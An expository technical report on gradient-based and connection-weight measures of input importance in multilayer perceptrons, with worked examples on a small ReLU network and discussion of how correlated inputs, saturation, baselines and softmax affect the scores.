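# Gradient and path-weight measures of input importance in multilayer perceptrons, and what they assume about correlated inputs

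## What does it mean for an input to matter to a neural network?

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. For example, it might use a hospital patient's age, heart rate and blood test results to predict their risk of dying. Such predictions are often accurate, but it is harder to see why one is high and another low, because each depends on hundreds or thousands of fitted numbers. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have proposed scores for how much each input matters.

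The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* divides measures of input importance into two approaches. Derivative-based scores measure how much the network's output, or its probability of error, changes when an input changes. Weight-based scores measure the size of the weights that lead out of an input. Neither type of score includes the correlations between inputs, which critics say makes the scores misleading. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what it means for an input to matter.

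### How the network computes

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the inputs. They feed a layer of hidden units, which are hidden only in the sense that their values are neither inputs nor outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. For hidden unit k,

zₖ = bₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + wₖ₂x₂ + …  and  hₖ = φ(zₖ),

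where wₖᵢ is the weight on the connection from input i to hidden unit k, bₖ is the bias and φ is the activation function. The output is a further weighted sum, y = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, with its own weights v and bias c. Deeper networks repeat the first step, and the hidden values of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, a paper on software for analysing MLPs, give the general version, with a layer number attached to every symbol.

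Two activation functions recur in this report. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like these between layers, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing.

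Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on a set of examples for which the right answer, the target, is known. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that the network is then evaluated on a separate test set, because it could memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones.

A network small enough to work out on paper will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

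- h₁ = relu(2x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = relu(−x₁ + x₂)
- y = h₁ + 2h₂

For the input (1, 2), meaning x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden values are h₁ = relu(4) = 4 and h₂ = relu(1) = 1, so the output is 4 + 2·1 = 6. For (2, 1), h₁ = relu(5) = 5 and h₂ = relu(−1) = 0, so the output is 5.

The partial derivative ∂y/∂x₁ is the rate at which y changes when x₁ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. At (2, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output from 5 to 5.2, so the partial derivative is 2. At (1, 2), the same increase raises h₁ by 0.2 and lowers h₂ by 0.1. These changes cancel because h₂ has a weight of 2 in the output, so the partial derivative is 0. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 at (2, 1) and 3 at (1, 2). The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives with respect to all the inputs.

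### Five meanings of importance

Whether x₁ is important to this network depends on what "important" means. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) distinguish several meanings: changing an input might change the real outcome, removing it might make the predictions worse, or changing it might change the prediction. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define what it means, in each sense of the word, for an input to have no importance. Together, these papers cover most of what people mean by importance. It helps to split "changes the prediction" into two senses, which makes five in total.

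*Sensitivity* is how much the output responds to a change in an input. The output is not sensitive to an input at a given point if its partial derivative with respect to that input is zero there. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish this zero-derivative condition from two stronger ones, that the input has no effect anywhere in the neighbourhood of the point and that it has no effect anywhere. In the example network, x₁ meets the first two conditions at (1, 2) but fails the third because it affects the output at (2, 1).

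*Contribution* is the share of one particular output that is due to one input, measured against a comparison value for that input. At (2, 1), changing x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 3, so x₁ contributed 2 relative to x₁ = 0. Multiplying the sensitivity at (2, 1) (2 per unit) by the change in x₁ (2 units) gives 4. The results differ because h₂ switches on once x₁ falls below 1, and the output then stops falling.

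Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse, but Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) test them separately in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of ReLU units to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable chaotic model well known in weather science. Because the system's equations are known, they could calculate reference values for both sensitivity and contribution without using the network. They found that the families of methods measured different things rather than approximating a single true explanation. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, yet its sensitivities and contributions could differ most from the physics in the regions where it forecast best. Good predictions are therefore not enough to justify interpreting the scores as physics.

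Raskutti and colleagues define an input's *predictive value* as the lowest expected error achievable without the input minus the lowest achievable with it. Because both terms are minima, the comparison allows for a new model trained on the remaining inputs, which may make up for the loss. *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons* (1998) applied this approach to MLPs, with measures that give lower bounds on the accuracy a classifier can still reach when rebuilt without an input. Predictive value also depends on the kind of model allowed. If the target is x₁² and a second input equals x₁², a linear model needs the second input to predict accurately, although that input holds no information that x₁ lacks.

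*Association* is a statistical relation between the input and the target, and it doesn't depend on a network. An input can be associated with the target on its own or when the other inputs are known, and these two versions can disagree. For example, if the inputs are two fair coin tosses and the target is 1 when they differ, knowing one toss doesn't help predict the target, but knowing both determines it.

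*Causal effect* is the change in the target that would result from changing the real-world quantity that the input represents. Changing only the number given to the model does not change that quantity, just as entering a lower blood pressure into a program does not treat the patient. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) uses separate terms for the quantity and the number, even though they normally have the same value.

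Sensitivity and contribution are properties of the fitted network, while association and causal effect are properties of the world, whether or not anyone trains a network. Predictive value falls somewhere between. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) takes its title from this distinction. The paper argues that in biological discovery, researchers care about the process that generated the data, not the particular trained model, and that many different models may represent that process equally well.

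### Asthma and pneumonia

A medical case shows how most of the five differ. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor). Another system in the project, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

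Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the care was so effective. Asthma was therefore negatively associated with death. It also had predictive value, at least while no other input recorded who would receive intensive care. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. If so, the predictions were sensitive to the asthma input, and switching it from "no" to "yes" would have lowered the predicted risk. For a patient without asthma, the input contributed nothing to the prediction if the baseline is "no asthma". The causal effect of asthma was the opposite of the association, since asthmatics are at much higher risk when they are not hospitalized.

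A score showing a strong negative influence for asthma would have correctly described the network, but a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The project's members could have fixed the asthma problem, but they dropped the neural networks because they had no way to find other problems like it. They used logistic regression instead, where they could see the asthma weight and change it by hand.

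### Inputs that vary together

In the pneumonia case, the trouble came from something missing from the data. The senses of importance can also differ when nothing is missing, because two inputs resemble each other. Raskutti and colleagues built ten artificial datasets, one of which had three pairs of near-duplicate inputs and a target that depended on the average of each pair. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the actual input, gave high scores to both members of each pair. Leaving out one input at a time and measuring the loss in accuracy assigned almost no importance to either member, so the six real inputs were hard to tell from twelve columns of pure noise. Both results are correct, because the function responds to each member of a pair, and a forecaster can do without either one as long as the other remains.

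Covariance is the standard measure of how two variables move together. It is the average, over all cases, of the product of the two variables' differences from their means. It is positive if the variables tend to be high together and low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Its size depends on the variables' units, but dividing it by both standard deviations removes the units and gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. For three cases with x₁ = 1, 2, 3 and x₂ = 2, 3, 4, the differences from the mean are −1, 0, 1 for both variables, so the covariance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 and the correlation is 1.

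Discussions of correlated inputs often use "orthogonal", "uncorrelated" and "independent" as if they were one word. They are not:

- Two variables are orthogonal if the products of their values, case by case, add up to zero, so that the two columns of numbers are at right angles as vectors.
- They are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero. This is the same sum with the means subtracted first.
- They are independent if knowing one tells nothing whatever about the other.

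The columns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are orthogonal, but their correlation is −1 because each is high exactly when the other is low. The columns (1, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 1, 2) are independent, and therefore uncorrelated, because every combination of values occurs equally often, but they are not orthogonal because their dot product is 9. The column (−1, 0, 1) and its elementwise square (1, 0, 1) are orthogonal and uncorrelated. The first determines the second, but correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship.

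When every variable has mean zero, "orthogonal" and "uncorrelated" are equivalent, which probably explains why the terms are used interchangeably. Friendly (2025), in *Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization and Regression*, for instance, writes of "uncorrelated (orthogonal) variables". This loose usage can mislead when interpreting importance scores, because inputs are always orthogonal in another sense. On a graph, the x₁ and x₂ axes meet at a right angle whatever the data look like. A partial derivative describes a step along one axis, but the right angle between the axes is no evidence that real cases ever differ in that direction alone.

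### The charge

If x₂ exceeds x₁ by one in every real case, as in (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), the example network's outputs for these three cases are 6, 9 and 12. Each additional unit of x₁ therefore comes with three more units of output. Yet ∂y/∂x₁ is zero in all three cases, because the partial derivative describes a change in x₁ with x₂ held fixed, and no two of these cases differ only in x₁.

Both families of scores are criticized for rating each input as though it could change while the others stayed fixed. Gradients make this assumption by definition. Path-weight methods, which multiply weights along the routes from an input to the output, use no data after training, so they cannot account for covariances between inputs. Methods that change an input by a large amount have a more obvious version of the same problem, because they can create impossible combinations of values. Mase and colleagues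 give examples that include patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic and people who finished high school before they were born. A gradient seldom involves such combinations because it measures the effect of only an infinitesimal change.

The zero for x₁ correctly describes sensitivity, which by definition concerns the function and not the distribution of the data, so reading it as a measure of association is a mistake. But this leaves open which function training will produce. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) points out that if two inputs often occur together, a model can put weight on either or both, and the attributions follow the resulting split. Pizarroso and colleagues maintain, on the contrary, that a network which predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives however it was trained. This cannot be right for inputs that are exact copies. The functions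 x₁, x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ then give identical predictions in every real case, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½).

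## How does a gradient measure what an input does to the output?

The chain rule expresses an input gradient in terms of the network's weights, which are fixed after training, and the slopes of its activation functions, which differ from case to case.

### Deriving the gradient

Suppose x₁ rises by a small amount. The total zₖ of hidden unit k changes by wₖ₁ times that amount. The hidden value hₖ changes by the change in zₖ times φ′(zₖ), the slope of the activation function at the unit's current total. The output then changes by vₖ times the change in hₖ. Multiplying these factors for each hidden unit and adding up the products gives

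∂y/∂xᵢ = v₁φ′(z₁)w₁ᵢ + v₂φ′(z₂)w₂ᵢ + …

with one term for each route from the input to the output. Matrices shorten the formula. Let W hold the weights, one row per hidden unit, and let D be a matrix with the slopes φ′(zₖ) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

∇y = Wᵀ D v,

where ∇y is the input gradient and v is the list of output weights. Each further layer adds one weight matrix and one slope matrix:

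∇y = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … v.

NeuralSens, software by Pizarroso and colleagues, computes this product for every case in a dataset. A case affects the product only through the slopes.

For a sigmoid unit the slope is φ(z)(1 − φ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its total is positive (the unit is on) and 0 when it is negative (the unit is off). The example network uses ReLUs, so its gradient depends only on which units are on. When h₁ is on it adds (2, 1) to the gradient, and when h₂ is on it adds 2·(−1, 1) = (−2, 2). That leaves four possibilities:

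| Units on | Example input | Output | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 2) | 6 | (0, 3) |
| h₁ only | (2, 1) | 5 | (2, 1) |
| h₂ only | (−2, 1) | 6 | (−2, 2) |
| neither | (−1, −2) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Inside each region the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. The gradient jumps at the border between two regions. Increasing x₁ can therefore raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which region the case falls in. The derivative does not exist exactly on a border, and NeuralSens follows the usual convention of setting the ReLU's slope to 0 there.

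### One score per input

Ranking the inputs for a whole dataset requires combining the gradients from all cases into one number per input. NeuralSens reports the mean, standard deviation, and root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) of each partial derivative over the cases. The mean absolute value is another common choice.

These summaries can disagree badly. Suppose the two inputs of the example network are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both hidden units are then on in 19.9% of cases, neither is on in another 19.9%, and each is on alone in 30.1%. Weighting the four gradients by these shares gives:

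| Summary of the partial derivatives | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 0 | 1.50 |
| mean absolute value | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| root mean square | 1.55 | 1.82 |
| standard deviation | 1.55 | 1.02 |

The gradient of the output with respect to x₁ is 2 in three cases out of ten and −2 in another three. These values cancel, so the mean gradient is zero even though x₁ affects the output. The mean absolute value and the root mean square avoid the cancellation but lose the sign.

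The cancellation happens in practice too. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. The derivative for temperature was positive in summer, when hot days mean more air conditioning, and negative in winter, when cold days mean more heating. Averaging the derivative over the year would hide much of temperature's effect, which is strong in both seasons.

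They suggest reading the mean and standard deviation of the derivative together. If both are near zero, the input has no effect. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the effect is linear, and if the standard deviation is large, the effect is non-linear. They tested this on a target equal to X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise, with a third input, X₃, that had no effect. The true derivatives are 2X₁, −0.5 and 0. A network with ten hidden units gave derivatives close to these. The derivative for X₁ had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 2, and the derivative for X₃ had a root mean square of 0.03.

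The last of these rules needs care because a large standard deviation in the derivative can come from an interaction between inputs as well as from a curved response. If y = x₁x₂, for example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which varies from case to case, even though y is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂.

Pizarroso and colleagues also retrained the network 50 times from random starting weights at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units). Once the network was large enough to predict well, the derivative summaries hardly varied between runs. They take this as evidence that accurate networks have the same derivatives however they were trained. But the three inputs were drawn independently, so the test doesn't show whether this holds for correlated inputs.

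### Units

A partial derivative has units of output per unit of input. Recording height in metres instead of centimetres makes the derivative for height 100 times as large, although the predictions stay the same. Ranking inputs by their raw gradients therefore depends partly on the units chosen for each input.

The usual remedy is to standardise every input before training, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The derivative then gives the change in output per standard deviation of the input, which equals the derivative with respect to the original input times that input's standard deviation.

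Standardising makes the score depend on who is in the sample. A hospital that sees only patients in their sixties will find a smaller score for age than one that sees all ages, even if an extra year adds the same risk in both. Standardising also uses only the variance of each input and none of the covariances, so it does not correct for correlation between inputs.

### From datasets to single cases

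Early users of these derivatives mostly wanted to know which inputs they could drop. Pizarroso and colleagues cite work on this by Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete in 1994 and by Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada in 1995. Ecologists also took up the method. In 1999 Dimopoulos and colleagues applied it to a network relating lead in grasses in Athens to features of the city. In 2003 Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared it, for ecologists, with other ways of measuring inputs' contributions.

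Around 2010, researchers turned to explaining single predictions. Baehrens and colleagues used gradients for this in 2010, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied them to images in 2013. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning behind the 2013 method. Near a given image, the network is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient gives its coefficients. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels, then displayed these values as an image called a saliency map.

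### The score before softmax

An image classifier has one output for each class, so anyone computing a gradient has to choose an output. The usual choice is the class's logit, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The conversion is the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the probabilities do not determine the logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. But it adds ∇g to the gradient of each logit, and g can be any differentiable function.

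The gradient of a logit can be large for an input that has no influence on any prediction. For example, if a two-class classifier has logits x₁ and 0, the gradient of its first logit with respect to (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged for every input, but it changes that gradient to (1, 5). By this measure, x₂ is now five times as important as x₁.

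This problem is more basic than correlated inputs, since the two classifiers agree on all inputs, not only on real cases. It is also easier to avoid, because the shared term cancels in the difference between two logits, in the probabilities and in the loss (the error measure that training reduces), and so doesn't affect their gradients. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) likewise finds that models that are equivalent near the given input have the same gradients after softmax but can have very different ones before it.

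Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that logit gradients on photographs often pick out sensible regions because a logit also serves as a rough estimate of how common an image is within its class. To test this, they trained a network on photographs in 100 classes, adding a training term that improved the estimate. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the estimate worse had the opposite effect on the gradients. If they are right, a clean saliency map may show more about what typical members of a class look like than about how the network tells the classes apart.

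### Saturation

Gradients taken after softmax shrink towards zero as the probability approaches 1. This problem, called saturation, arises wherever a function flattens out. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and its output y is the sigmoid of 10x − 5. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0.007 to 0.993, so the input accounts for the entire rise. But the slope falls from 2.5 at x = 0.5 to 0.066 at x = 1.

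*Gradients of Counterfactuals* reports the same thing in a 22-layer image network. The network gave one photograph a score of 0.994 for "reflex camera", but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose to 0.997.

They then took 30 random images and gradually brightened each one from black to its full intensity. The score levelled off for every image, and for most it did so by a fifth of full brightness. Softmax was only part of the cause, because the logits and the middle-layer values also levelled off. The researchers guess that gradients for important inputs are large early in training and fade once the network has learned to use those inputs. If so, a small gradient can be a sign that an input matters a great deal.

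Three variants try to get around this.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each partial derivative by the value of the input:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

In the example network at (2, 1), this gives x₁ a score of 4, as worked out earlier, and x₂ a score of 1. The scores add up exactly to the output, 5, because the network has only ReLUs and no biases. In general they don't. The method also does little to correct for saturation, since the score for the sigmoid at x = 1 is still only 0.066.

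**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled in each input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, a program averages the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to y(x) − y(x′). For the sigmoid, with a baseline of 0, the score is 0.987, which is the whole rise in the output. Economists used the formula to divide the cost of a project among its participants before it was applied to networks.

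*Gradients of Counterfactuals* tested integrated gradients by blacking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels in each of 150 images. On average, this reduced the class score more than blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the largest plain gradients. The paper notes that images with missing pixels look unnatural, which may itself lower the score.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

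scoreᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂y/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is a fresh draw of noise from a normal distribution. It mainly helps with jumps. The point (1, 1) in the example network lies on the border where h₂ switches on, with a gradient of (0, 3) on one side and (2, 1) on the other. With a little noise, half the copies fall on each side and the average is (1, 2). SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is wide enough to reach the part of the function that still slopes.

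The first two variants require a choice of baseline, and gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two handwritten-digit classifiers that gave the same outputs. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. Their plain gradients were identical. Gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both when the baseline was a black image.

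There is often no natural baseline like black. In the example network at (2, 1), integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives x₁ a score of 4, the same as gradient times input. From (0, 1), which differs from the input only in x₁, it gives x₁ a score of 2, which matches its contribution as defined earlier. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey more than a hundred works on attribution and conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. They want researchers to report the baseline along with the scores.

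### How different can the variants be?

Researchers often defend an attribution method by listing the axioms it satisfies. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that three popular ones leave surprisingly little freedom:

- completeness: the scores add up to y(x) − y(x′)
- sensitivity (in a special sense): an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero
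- linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores

If a model depends on only one input, the first two axioms give that input the whole change in output. Linearity extends this to any linear model, where each input's score must be its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. A smooth non-linear model equals a linear approximation plus a remainder, so each input's score is its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus whatever the method assigns to it from the remainder.

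Taimeskhanov and Garreau limit that last part by adding a continuity condition, under which a small change in the model's outputs changes the scores by at most L times as much. If the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the part due to the remainder is then at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of inputs and M is the largest curvature of the model. M is zero for a linear model, so the match is exact.

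It is less clear what this implies for real networks. For the one-input sigmoid, L is 2 and M is about 9.6, so the bound is also about 9.6, even though the score cannot exceed 1. The actual gap between integrated gradients and gradient times input at x = 1 is 0.92, nearly as large as it could be.

With two or more inputs, integrated gradients does not satisfy the continuity condition, so the bound does not cover it. For example, adding the ripple ε·sin((x₁ − x₂)/ε) to a model changes its output by at most ε, but changes the integrated gradients at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), by (1, −1), however small ε is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau do cite separate theoretical and experimental work in which integrated gradients behaved much like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. The safest reading is that the variants agree where a network is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, but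 may disagree where it saturates.

### A theorem about knots

The best-known success of gradient saliency on an MLP comes from knot theory, a branch of pure mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and an invariant is a quantity that is the same for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

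They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 sigmoid units to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from the algebraic side, from a list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots in the test set, against a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. This meant the measurements and the signature were connected in some way, but the network's predictions did not explain how.

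For each input, they computed the mean absolute gradient of the loss over the dataset. Using the loss avoided the softmax problem. They had also rescaled the inputs. The paper says they divided by the variance, although dividing by the standard deviation is what removes the units. They retrained the network ten times to get error bars for the scores. Three inputs scored clearly higher than the rest, and all three describe the shape of the knot's "cusp": the real and imaginary parts of a quantity μ, and a quantity λ.

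The team checked the scores by training a new network on those three inputs alone. It predicted as well as the original, which is direct evidence that the three inputs are predictive. The mathematicians on the team then found that the three combine into one number, the real part of λ/μ, which they named the natural slope. A linear model using only the slope also reached 78%.

Their first conjecture was that twice the signature differs from the slope by less than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported it, but the team then constructed knots that broke it. The theorem they finally proved was

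|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³,

where σ is the signature, vol the volume, c a constant and inj the injectivity radius, another geometric measurement that had scored among the next highest. The saliency scores narrowed the search. The definition of the slope, the counterexamples and the proof came from people.

Topologists still work this way. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify three-dimensional spaces, each represented by a long list of integers. One task was to recognise homology spheres, which share certain algebraic properties with an ordinary sphere. By definition, these are the spaces for which a certain matrix has determinant 1 or −1. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two classes, was 93%.

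To interpret the first network, they trained a second one to reproduce its logits from ten known quantities, and scored those quantities by saliency and two other methods. All three methods ranked the matrix's smallest eigenvalue at or near the top, ahead of the determinant. The researchers then proved that every homology sphere in one family of these spaces has a small smallest eigenvalue. Spaces that aren't homology spheres can have one too, which would explain some of the first network's mistakes. But the second network reproduced the logits poorly in this task, and the researchers call its rankings only suggestive.

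Their "feature saliency" also differs from the plain gradient because it replaces the slope φ′(zₖ) in the chain rule with the hidden value hₖ. In the example network at (1, 2), it would give both inputs a score of 6, whereas the gradient is (0, 3), so two papers that report "saliency" may have computed different quantities.

### Bright pixels in an empty block

Gradients can also mislead when the inputs are uncorrelated. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that inputs with larger gradients matter more to a prediction. They built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew in advance which part of each image was informative. Each image has two square blocks, stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the class to predict, and the other holds a fixed pattern of lines that carries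 no information about the class.

An MLP and a deeper image network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the gradients were large in both blocks. In a second version of the dataset, the digit was always on top, and the gradients were large only in the digit's block. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for the effect in which the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

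A simpler dataset of theirs shows why. Each case has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the class label (1 or −1), and the others are all zero. No two inputs are ever non-zero together, so every covariance is zero, but the inputs are not independent, since a non-zero value in one means the rest are zero. For data of this kind, Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide MLP with one hidden layer can separate the classes as widely as possible and still have gradients of equal size for every input where the label might appear. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units classified every test case correctly and had equal gradients for the first five inputs.

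The gradient is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a signal in any of the five places would have changed the output. It fails only as a measure of contribution, meaning which input produced this particular prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input identifies the right one here, because the other four inputs are zero. This would not work on BlockMNIST itself, where the empty block also has bright pixels. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to make it misclassify them, did work there. The gradients of networks trained this way highlighted only the digit.

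Shah and colleagues also tested the assumption on ordinary image datasets. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, trained a new network on those pixels, and compared it with one trained on the pixels with the smallest gradients. For MLPs, the large-gradient pixels were clearly more useful on photographs of house numbers, but mostly no better than a random choice on pictures of clothing. Deeper networks trained on two sets of photographs were more accurate with the smallest-gradient pixels than with the largest-gradient ones whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept.

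All these tests evaluate rankings made separately for each image. Davies and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset, which makes leakage less harmful. An average over the simpler dataset would correctly separate the five inputs that sometimes carry the signal from the five that never do.

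## How do path-weight methods read importance from the connection weights?

Path-weight methods need no cases, only the trained weights. In a network with one hidden layer, each route passes through one hidden unit and so has two weights to multiply. The example network has four routes:

| Input | Product through h₁ | Product through h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 · 1 = 2 | −1 · 2 = −2 |
| x₂ | 1 · 1 = 1 | 1 · 2 = 2 |

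The methods differ in how they combine these products, and above all in whether they keep the minus signs.

### Adding up the routes with their signs

The connection-weight score is the sum of an input's products:

scoreᵢ = v₁w₁ᵢ + v₂w₂ᵢ + …

This gives a score of 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂.

Many papers call this Olden's method, and Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, credit it to a 2004 paper by Olden and colleagues. But Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, had already described a measure by Yoon and colleagues that takes the same sums and divides each by the total of their absolute values. This division never changes the ranking of the inputs. In the example network, Yoon's measure gives x₁ 0% and x₂ 100%.

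Without the division, the size of a score means little by itself. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for a function in the statistics language R, advises comparing scores only between inputs of the same model.

For deeper networks, Koenen and Wright give a rule that works backwards from the output. Each unit's score is a sum over the units it feeds in the next layer, in which each term is the connecting weight times the next unit's score. In matrix form,

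score = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ … v,

which is the gradient formula without the slope matrices. Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer:

- g₁ = relu(h₁ − h₂)
- g₂ = relu(h₂)
- y = g₁ + 3g₂

Then h₁ scores 1·1 = 1, and h₂ scores −1·1 + 1·3 = 2. These equal the output weights of the original network, so the inputs again score 0 and 3. But the two networks compute different functions. For the input (−2, 1), the original gives 6 and the deeper one gives 9. The scores don't reflect this difference because the formula leaves out the activation functions. It also leaves out the biases.

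Working backwards also saves a great deal of computing. The network that Davies and colleagues trained on knots had three hidden layers of 300 units, so 27 million paths connect each input to each output. The matrix product adds up their contributions without listing the paths.

Koenen and Wright mention a version for single cases, which multiplies each input's path-weight score by that input's value. At (2, 1) this gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3, although the output is 5 and setting x₁ to 0 would lower it by 2. The path-weight scores are the same for every case, so this version cannot reflect which hidden units are on.

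Researchers still use the signed score on large problems. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies the score across several layers to rank genes by their importance for blood pressure. The paper also cautions that there is no gold standard method for ranking a network's inputs.

### Garson's percentages

Garson published a different score in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991. It drops the signs and turns the weights into percentages:

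1. At each hidden unit, take the absolute values of the incoming weights and divide each by their total. This gives each input a share of the unit.
2. Multiply the shares by the absolute value of the unit's output weight.
3. For each input, add up the results over all the hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the scores add up to 100%.

In the example network, h₁ has incoming weights of 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so their shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying by its output weight of 1 leaves these shares unchanged. The incoming weights of h₂ are −1 and 1, so the shares are 1/2 each, and multiplying by its output weight of 2 gives 1 each. The totals are 5/3 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₂, or 55.6% and 44.4%.

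An alternative version of the formula first multiplies each incoming weight at a hidden unit by that unit's output weight, then divides each product by the sum of the products at that unit. The output weight cancels because it appears in every product. The totals for the example network are then 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 and 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, or 58.3% and 41.7%.

It is hard to establish which version is Garson's own. Mak and Blanning, citing the 1991 article, print the version that keeps the output weights. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2019) calls the cancelling version the original and the other a modification. The R code for NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* uses the cancelling version. Its documentation cites Garson and refers readers to the appendix of a 1995 paper by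 Goh for the details.

Mak and Blanning are probably right about Garson's method. They wrote only seven years after Garson's article, and they remark that the method puts more emphasis on the output weights than Yoon's does, which would be strange if those weights cancelled in its formula. NeuralNetTools elsewhere describes the algorithm as "modified by Goh", so Goh's paper may have introduced the cancellation.

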